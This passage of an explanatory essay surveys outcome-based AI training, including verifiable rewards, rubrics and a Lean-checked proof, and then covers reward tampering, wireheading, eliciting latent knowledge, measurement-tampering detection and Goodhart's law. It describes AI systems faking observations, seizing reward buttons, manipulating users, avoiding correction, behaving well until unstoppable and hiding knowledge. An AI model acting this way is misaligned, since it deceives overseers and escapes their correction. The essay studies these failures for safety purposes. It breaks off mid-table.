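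The moral graph draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Edelman and colleagues say that one value can improve on another by correcting something it got wrong or left out, or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, respect for the listener may explain when to choose honesty over tact. At the hospital, a nurse might decide that survival and dignity both matter because she respects the patient. This would explain why she may tie the wrists of the man who asked to be restrained, but not those of every patient who wakes up confused.

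A model that recorded such reasons could help with cases that no list of restraints and sedatives covers. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also don't show that a system using such a model would make better decisions than one following well-written principles.

Edelman and colleagues' economic proposal also depends on measuring outcomes. They imagine an AI intermediary that negotiates for thousands of customers and pays companies according to how much they help each customer flourish, as that customer understands it. The hospital's AI supplier might earn more if a patient who wanted to walk her dog again could do so three months after surgery. This captures more of what she values than survival to day 30, but someone still has to find out whether she can walk the dog and how much the AI contributed. Edelman and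 colleagues list how to measure such benefits in a way that resists manipulation as an open problem.

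## Training on outcomes that can be checked

A computer can check whether x = 3 solves an equation, but not whether a patient's care was dignified. Where an automatic check exists, developers can reward an AI for right answers without knowing how to reach those answers themselves. This method has worked very well in mathematics and programming, and its success there is the strongest practical argument for stating objectives as outcomes. Some researchers want to extend the method to health, education and science.

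### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton criticise the usual way of rewarding language models, in which a person rates the model's advice before anyone has tried it. They argue that a system trained this way cannot discover a good strategy that the rater undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the AI acts. For a cake recipe, the reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake and reports whether it was good, instead of from an expert who has only read the recipe.

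There are many such signals, including exam results, heart rates, energy use and profits. A general-purpose assistant can't pursue just one of them for everybody, so Silver and Sutton suggest adding a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or on Spanish exam results for one who asks for help learning Spanish.

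The user also gives feedback, such as how satisfied they are, and the network changes its selection in response. Suppose the fitness assistant raises the step count by sending the user on midnight walks, and the user complains of exhaustion. The network could then give more weight to sleep and less to steps. The AI learns constantly from the signals, so occasional human feedback to the network can guide a large amount of automatic learning. The hospital's backers did something similar by hand when they subtracted points for restraint and then for sedation.

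Silver and Sutton think this arrangement could stop an AI from turning all the Earth's resources into paperclips, because people would show concern long before it finished, but they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They only sketch the proposal and report no experiments with it. Their evidence comes from tasks where the reward was already clear. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

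### Learning from right and wrong answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a language model can learn from verifiable rewards, which an automatic check calculates. The first version, R1-Zero, wrote out its reasoning for a mathematics problem and put the final answer in a fixed place so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the check ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for using the right format, but nobody scored its reasoning.

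The training method compares several answers to the same question. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its score relative to the group is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer scores about −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at each step. If three of the four answers were correct, each of those would score about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73.

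If all four answers are wrong, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for difficult problems, and mentions a later method that leaves out questions the model never solves. Another method drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra influence to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. With one correct answer in 16, that answer scores 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it.

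DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. It also learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although the reward did not score any of these. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists many projects that used the same two types of reward, including one with only about 5,000 training examples.

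The reward didn't measure readability either, and R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

Training of this kind needs a huge number of quick, low-risk attempts. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. A hospital that performs 200 operations a year would need more than 26,000 years to collect as many outcomes, and it can't operate on the same patient 16 times to compare the results. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion of whether an AI could learn by trial and error to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver, one of the panelists, recommended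 the method for "areas where mistakes are small".

### Rewarding answers or reasoning steps

Checking only the final answer gives full marks to a solution with two errors that cancel out. Similarly, a hospital's survival rate counts a patient who survives a reckless operation the same as one who survives a careful one. Researchers have therefore also tried rewarding the individual steps of a solution.

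*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* compared training on final answers with training on each step of a solution, using school mathematics, in 2022. Training only on final answers produced about as many correct answers and required less human labelling. But the models needed feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback, to get the reasoning right. The next year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used reward models to choose the best of many solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on people's ratings of each step chose better than one trained on final answers, and it picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems.

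Early in its project, DeepSeek nevertheless gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives the company's reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. If another model does the judging, the system learns to exploit that model's mistakes, and the developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for final answers to reasoning problems for the same reason.

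These results are compatible because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, whereas DeepSeek needed a reward that would stay reliable through thousands of rounds of training. A program that compares two numbers has far fewer exploitable weaknesses than a model that evaluates an argument.

Interest in judging reasoning steps continued after DeepSeek's success. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rewards based on written criteria, describes methods that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is right. Such criteria can catch some flaws that checking only the answer misses, but they bring back a judge that the system can learn to exploit.

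### When the test is the goal

Most automatic checks cover only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A proof checker, by contrast, examines every step from the axioms to the conclusion. If the goal is a valid proof of a particular formal statement and the checker works correctly, passing the check is the same as reaching the goal.

People still have to write the right statement. Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, counts 0 as a natural number. Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2". This is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI rewarded for proving or disproving the statement could refute it in one line. The checker would correctly accept the refutation, but it would not refute Fermat's actual theorem, which covers only positive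 integers.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to check by reading.

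The communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks: the formal statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, the code had to prove that exact statement, and the proof had to be valid. Software could do most of this, but the first check depended on experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined Mathlib's definition. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis as Mathlib defines it.

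A checker is software, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that researchers discovered several in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked, but he built a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. His checker was one of several independent checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

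AI has proved many other results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that OpenAI released 377 in October, most of them from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly. These results show how much people can gain from a reliable check, but not how much training on checkable rewards contributed, because the models also learned from human writing. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician published a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary prose. Readers had to look for errors themselves, and with help from AI models they reported problems within hours.

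Even a perfect check covers only the goal it was built for. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that a checker cannot provide understanding. Alpöge himself has not mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly. People can now know whether the hypothesis is true, but those who hoped a proof would explain why must wait for that simpler version.

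### Rubrics for tasks without an automatic check

Most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. Medical advice, for example, has no single correct answer for a program to compare it with, but a language model can check it against a list of criteria, or rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in medicine and science. For each question, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

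Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before surgery. A good answer must include advice to consult the surgical team first (essential, weight 1.0) and should explain the risk of a clot (important, 0.7). It could also mention when patients usually restart the drug (optional, 0.3), and it must not give a stopping date if the drug is unknown (pitfall, 0.9). An answer that meets every criterion except explaining the clot risk earns (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or about 0.76. A verifiable reward is the simplest case of this formula, with a single criterion that a program can check.

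The researchers also tried giving the whole rubric to the judging model and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better than the fixed weights, though it's harder to see why an answer got its mark. They trained a small open model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was up to 7%.

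A separate comparison on 1,000 of the medical conversations helps explain the gain:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Rubrics improved the results further, but the best results still depended on someone already knowing what a good answer looked like. The same model judged answers in training and in the HealthBench test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The science result avoids this problem because each multiple-choice question has a right answer.

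Rubrics can also be combined with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study that used checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone. DeepSeek mixed its rewards similarly when it used R1-Zero's methods to build a general assistant. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. That stage raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of conversational answers, from 75.6 to 92.3.

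Rubrics extend the training method to many more tasks, but they score what the AI writes rather than what happens as a result. Silver and Sutton wanted to replace this kind of judgement, which is made before the consequences are known. Medical advice can meet every criterion in a rubric and still lead to harm because the criteria left something out or the patient misunderstood.

### Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton

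The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that Silver and Sutton's plan would be disastrous with a sufficiently capable AI. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) starts with their own examples. An AI that maximises some function of heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the AI off, or it could attach the step tracker to a machine that shakes it. An AI that maximises the user's Spanish exam result in five years' time could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

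Silver and Sutton would expect the user's complaints to correct such behaviour. Byrnes replies that if the user's satisfaction affects the reward, the AI can increase its reward by pressuring or manipulating the user. He also doesn't think a clever choice of signals would help. A network could combine 100 signals into countless different rewards, but he expects a powerful AI to behave dangerously under every one of them.

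Developers already deal with bad behaviour by turning a system off, changing its reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while, but it fails once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody can stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

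His argument is about future systems that learn nearly all their behaviour from rewards. He thinks that current language models are mostly kind because they learned from human text, though he sees worrying signs in those with more reinforcement learning. A model that solves mathematics problems safely is therefore little evidence against him. (Current models do sometimes cheat on their tasks, at rates that researchers have measured.)

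A commenter on his essay gave the best reply, imagining that someone sympathetic to Silver might say that alignment is a real problem and the sketch doesn't solve it, but researchers will have time to find and correct mistakes before AI can do irreparable harm. Another commenter added that reward hacking makes AI less useful, so companies may have to solve it to make progress. For example, a system that writes convincing but worthless papers doesn't help with research.

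Byrnes doubts that commercial pressure will be enough. He imagines a person who tells an AI to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after confirming that the money is there. Because a fake result wouldn't earn the reward, the AI could be very profitable, but it would still have a reason to seize the button as soon as it could. He also thinks the button would fail for AI safety research, because people would press it for any argument that convinced them, including a wrong one. The commenter was more hopeful, since checking a solution is often much easier than finding it.

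Learning from mistakes is reasonable when people can notice and undo them. If a fitness assistant recommends too much running, the user can complain and rest. A hospital has less room for error, because some mistakes are fatal and satisfaction reports leave out the patients who died. Byrnes hasn't shown that every combination of signals would lead to disaster, but Silver and Sutton haven't identified one that would be safe to maximise. They also want agents to pursue goals for months or years with little supervision, which they acknowledge gives people fewer chances to intervene. To rely on correction, developers would have to begin with tasks where failures are small and visible, and extend the AI's freedom only as they learned how it fails.

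## The difference between the state of the world and what is observed

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they notice them. If Byrnes's fitness assistant attaches the step tracker to a shaking machine, the tracker records a long walk even though the user stayed on the sofa. The user wanted exercise, but the training process receives only the tracker's count.

The same substitution happens whenever developers train an AI on outcomes in the world, because a program can calculate the reward only from the information that reaches it, such as camera images, button presses or database entries. While the hospital's file on its patients is accurate, the AI can raise the reward only by saving patients. Once the AI can affect the file in some other way, it can raise the reward without saving them.

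### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives a small example of the problem. Someone wants an AI to put an apricot on a plate. An observer watches the plate through a camera and presses a reward button whenever an apricot appears. At first, the AI can get the reward only by putting an apricot there. A more capable AI could use a convincing fake, take control of the button, or alter the signal that the button sends.

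The article also gives a toy model in which hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The AI receives a percept S, such as the camera image, and a reward R. During training, the designers limit the AI's actions, for example by keeping every number it outputs between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, the AI can change only some of the hidden variables, the others stay at zero, and R always equals E₁.

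Later the designers lift the limit. The AI can now change the other variables, and some of their values produce a reward when E₁ is 0. Suppose the AI succeeds in placing an apricot in 90% of attempts, while one of its new actions earns the reward every time without an apricot. Further training will favour the new action. The earlier training gave the AI no reason to prefer apricots, because pursuing apricots and pursuing the reward had earned the same score in every attempt.

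The designers want an AI that uses its new abilities to place apricots more reliably. They could add a signal, Q, that reports interference with R, but a sufficiently capable AI could interfere with Q as well. Arbital suggests using Q only for a while. The designers would expand the AI's options several times while Q marked each fake way of earning the reward, then switch Q off and expand the options again. An AI that still placed real apricots might have learned a general rule.

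Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects the rule might be too narrow. The AI might learn only to avoid interfering with its own reward, and it might stop placing apricots if a stranger began tampering with the button. He would be more confident in a method that directed the AI at the cause of the camera image. Nobody had tested the toy model when the article appeared.

### Three objectives for the same task

An AI could choose a plan based on the reward it predicts, the camera images it expects, or the state of the plate in its model of the world. The table shows how each objective would score three plans if the AI predicts their effects correctly.

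| Plan | Predicted reward | Score for the camera image | Score for the modelled plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apricot on the plate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Put a picture of an apricot in front of the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Take control of the reward button | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study the first two objectives with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between an AI and its surroundings and lets the AI replace its incoming observations with any others. An AI that maximises reward can set the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing. For r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

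Such an AI may still act on the world. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can replace the AI's program with a useless one. The AI already receives the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if its program is replaced. It therefore behaves exactly like an AI whose only goal is to survive.

Small trained systems also tamper if they have an easy way to do it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents in simple simulated worlds, with a bounded reward for keeping an internal level, like hunger, satisfied. In one world, the agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When the researchers added an action that tampered with the reward, the agents solved it in only 2 of 80. In another world, the number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to none, where the researchers had expected 6. Bounding the reward did not remove the incentive to tamper with it. However,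 the researchers built the tampering action into these worlds, so the agents did not have to invent one.

### Scoring the future with today's objective

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. The solution is to have the AI judge possible futures with its present scoring function, instead of predicting what the reward device will output. If the present function gives points for images of apricots, seizing the button earns the AI no points.

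In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) work out what this change achieves. In their example, an agent moves around a grid containing rocks and diamonds. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who will correct the function, or visit two squares that change the rewards directly.

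An agent that maximises its reward signal changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward function has no reason to do this. But if it foresees that the user's correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or change the rewards itself, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

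The hospital's backers would need the last of these designs because they corrected the reward when the AI recommended tying patients' wrists. An AI that protected its original objective would have had a reason to hide the practice from them. Everitt and colleagues also state assumptions that designers could easily miss, such as that the reward function must affect the world only through the AI's actions. If other people could read the reward function, the AI might gain by changing it to make itself look more cooperative.

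None of this stops the AI from putting a picture in front of the camera. Ring and Orseau consider an AI whose goal is to see a particular series of observations, and the goal loses half its value with each step the AI takes. If the AI can fake the observations with a "delusion box" in one step but needs four steps to produce them honestly, it will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above one in eight. Of their four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. However, it values apricots and patients only as things to learn about.

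A scoring function could depend on everything the AI has done as well as everything it has observed. Everitt and colleagues show that, if some fixed way of behaving reliably completes the task, such a function can prevent this kind of tampering by rewarding only that behaviour. But a designer who knew the right behaviour could program it directly, and wouldn't need an objective based on outcomes.

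### Scoring the world as the AI models it

Bill Hibbard proposed basing the objective on the AI's model of its environment. If the AI plans to put a picture in front of the camera, it has to represent both the picture and the empty plate behind it to predict what will happen. The objective then gives the plan no points, even though the camera image looks right. Everitt and colleagues find that this approach can remove the incentive to fake observations, provided that the AI's observations sometimes show whether it has completed the task and that the scoring function reads the model correctly.

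The AI also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that inaccurate models cause simpler failures than wireheading, such as shooting yourself because you mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. The hospital's AI could make a similar mistake about deaths at home, which the discharge file doesn't include.

Reading the model correctly is hard because a large model has a huge number of internal numbers, none of them labeled, and their meanings can change with training. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that a patient is alive as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring function that still read the first number as the chance of survival would then reward the AI for deaths.

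Demski considers training a classifier to find the right part of the model from examples that people label by whether a bridge gets built. The classifier could learn what a bridge is, but it could also learn "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in this training data". The second rule always fits the labels at least as well, because it also fits any mistakes. More examples of fake bridges can't rule it out, because an example that contradicted it would have to be labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

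People could instead judge invented cases where nobody labels anything. The hospital might ask whether a patient is alive in a world with no records office. Such cases separate the two rules, but the AI would have to describe the invented world, as its model represents it, in terms people understand.

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the difficulty goes beyond labels. People care about things they infer rather than sense. For example, they want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds with pictures of mass graves low, but misses killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

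The AI cannot simply adopt the person's model of the world, because parts of it may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but in a better model the goal may not refer to anything. Some concepts should be easier to transfer. Even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, since studying one tree helps predict others. "Patient" is probably more like "tree" than "ghost", but the hospital would still have to decide whether its objective counts a brain-dead patient on a ventilator as alive.

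### Asking the AI what happened

If people can't find where the model represents the patient, they might train the AI to tell them about the patient. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a good video might mean that the diamond is safe or that someone has tampered with the camera.

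To predict the false video, the AI must somehow represent the tampering that produces it. The researchers want to extract this information, which they call latent knowledge. They imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, where they know the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't understand.

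Two reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" converts the AI's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor might record what is at every position in space, the translator would look for the position that contains the diamond. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If the diamond is gone but the AI has made the video show it in place, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. But if the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, the simulator fits their answers better.

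Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it. The builder might ask someone to plan a hidden theft and then label the result. The planner knows which of a hundred weaknesses in the system the theft used, but an observer might not think to check that one. The breaker answers that the reporter could imitate an observer who checks all hundred, and it would still miss a weakness that no person understands.

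The builder can also penalise features that dishonest reporters are likely to have:

| What the builder penalises | Why it might favour the translator | The breaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole human view of the world | Translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | Imitating people may still take less time if the training questions are easy enough |
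| Use of the predictor's late calculations | The simulator has to wait for the finished video | A reporter can stop as soon as it finds that the diamond is safe or that people will think so |

The penalty on computing time is the most promising of the three, because the researchers cannot rule out that some set of training questions would make it work. They consider a method defeated if it fails in any plausible case, so their counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a simulator. They use such a strict test because a method that works on today's systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones.

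They call matching the AI's concepts to human concepts "ontology identification." They examine this part of the problem most closely, and in 2021 they did not know whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

### A benchmark for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns part of this problem into an experiment, using four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. The measurements are always right in the "trusted" examples, but in the "untrusted" ones they are sometimes all positive even though the thing did not happen. A detector has to tell these fake positives from real ones without access to the correct answers for the untrusted examples during training.

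The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers compared several techniques with simple baselines and with models they had trained on the correct answers.

| Collection | What the detector must find out | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still there after a short program runs | Three readings of the vault's contents | Four techniques beat the baselines |
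| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will really make its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description requires | Results of its tests | The baselines did best |

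The diamond collection had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake positives. The paper reports in one passage that the techniques almost matched a model trained on the correct answers for this collection, but in another that none came close.

The technique that did best on the stories relies on failed tampering. If an AI alters two measurements but misses another, the measurements disagree. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which every measurement was positive. The hospital could similarly study patients listed as alive in its own file but dead in a national register. The method works only if the AI's tampering sometimes fails, and two of the four collections contained no strong evidence of failed attempts.

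The collection of programs is also only loosely about tampering. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, although nobody has tampered with the tests.

### Related results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have looked inside language models for hidden knowledge or unusual processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity reveals when it has switched to an unusual way of answering. As in the tampering benchmark, guessing scores 0.5. On addition and subtraction, detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, and the best ones had perfect scores. On questions about population, they averaged 0.91 for a model from Mistral but 0.49 for one from Meta. On sentiment, they did little better than chance for either model. The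 best detectors are less useful than their scores suggest, because identifying them requires knowing the right answers.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques in every setting involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which did not require access to its internal activity.

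*MechELK* (2026) uses a model's internal activity. It locates parts of the model that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, checks whether changing them has the expected effect, and then extracts the knowledge without retraining the model. It found latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

These are useful advances, but the researchers already knew the correct answers and could check the results against them. In the vault example, people need the method most when they have no other way to find out what happened. The success rates also come from tests in which no AI was searching for plans that a detector would miss. Suppose a tampering detector caught 78.3% of 1,000 plans that would falsify the hospital's records. An AI searching for the plan with the highest reward could still choose from the 217 that the detector missed. Roger and colleagues recognised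 the same gap in their benchmark and recommended testing detectors against systems that learn to evade them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to change the AI's answers instead of detecting false ones. It trains a model under evaluators who can see more or less of what is happening, then asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hospital could train its AI under some reviewers who see only the discharge form, others who also see the death register, and others who call the family. But even the best of these reviewers can be fooled, so the AI might learn to satisfy a very thorough but fallible reviewer instead of an ideal one.

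The hospital can also look for effects that a false record would not have. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a diagram of causes and effects to separate errors in recording a variable from real changes in how it behaves. A real death changes later events as well as the record, since a patient who is alive on day 30 will probably collect prescriptions and attend appointments. Such checks work well against clerical errors but less well against an AI that also manages the appointments, so the hospital should get some of its evidence from sources the AI cannot alter.

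## What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Suppose the hospital takes its death counts from a national register that the AI cannot alter. The counts are now accurate, but the objective still leaves out dignity, consent and every death after day 30. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

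### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four effects that go by this name. The regressional effect appears whenever a measure equals the goal plus some random error. Options with high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be lucky. If the true value U and the error both follow bell curves, are independent, and the error averages zero, the expected true value of an option with score m is

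E[U | m] = average + (m − average) × var(U) / (var(U) + var(error))

Suppose a group of hospitals tries many care plans on 200 patients each. The plans' true death rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the fraction in the formula is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.98), or about 0.2. A plan with a recorded death rate of 1% appears one point better than average, but its expected true rate is 1.8%. With 5,000 patients per plan, the fraction rises to 0.86, and the expected true rate for the same recorded rate falls to 1.14%.

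Every imperfect measure has this effect, but it is mild. The plan with the best score is still the best bet, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for the error with Bayes' rule, as the formula does.

The extremal effect appears when optimisation leads to situations unlike those where people observed the link between measure and goal. Suppose patients in the hospital's records received between one and three units of a blood thinner, and deaths fell with each extra unit. An AI that fits a straight line to these records might recommend ten units, which would cause bleeding. The measuring instrument can also fail at extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. *Embedded Agency* compares this effect to extrapolating beyond the data, and considers it harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

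The causal effect occurs when an AI acts on a measure that is correlated with the desired outcome but doesn't cause it. Patients who walk on the second day after surgery may survive more often because they were healthier to begin with. If the AI tells nurses to get every patient out of bed on day two, more patients will walk but deaths may not fall. The hospital could still use early walking to predict who will survive, since a prediction doesn't change who walks.

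The adversarial effect involves other people or systems with their own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The New York surgeons' high-risk patients lost out in a similar way after the state published each surgeon's mortality figures.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories don't match the original discussion. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. More patients per plan would reduce random error, for example, but would not help with a surgeon who refuses difficult cases.

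### When rare errors decide the result

The regressional effect is mild only if very large errors are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. Further optimisation is useless for the true goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful to it in the strong form.

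Suppose the true quality of care plans follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI scores plans exactly, except that a database fault adds points to one plan in 10,000, and the faults vary enormously in size. If the AI picks the best of 100 plans, probably none will have a fault, and the true quality of its choice will be about 2.5. If it picks from a million plans, about 100 will have faults, and it will pick the one with the largest fault. The true quality of that plan is 0 on average, no better than a plan chosen at random.

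*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful. In the catastrophic case, at the other extreme, the expected true value falls without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Designers would also find it hard to tell which case applies, because they would have to know about errors too rare to appear in their data.

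### What happens to the things an objective omits

An accurate measure can also fail because it covers only some of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of each is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system's objective includes only some of the attributes.

Their example is a service that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, because these are easier to measure. Suppose the first two attributes start at 1 and the others at 7, and nothing can fall below zero:

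| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
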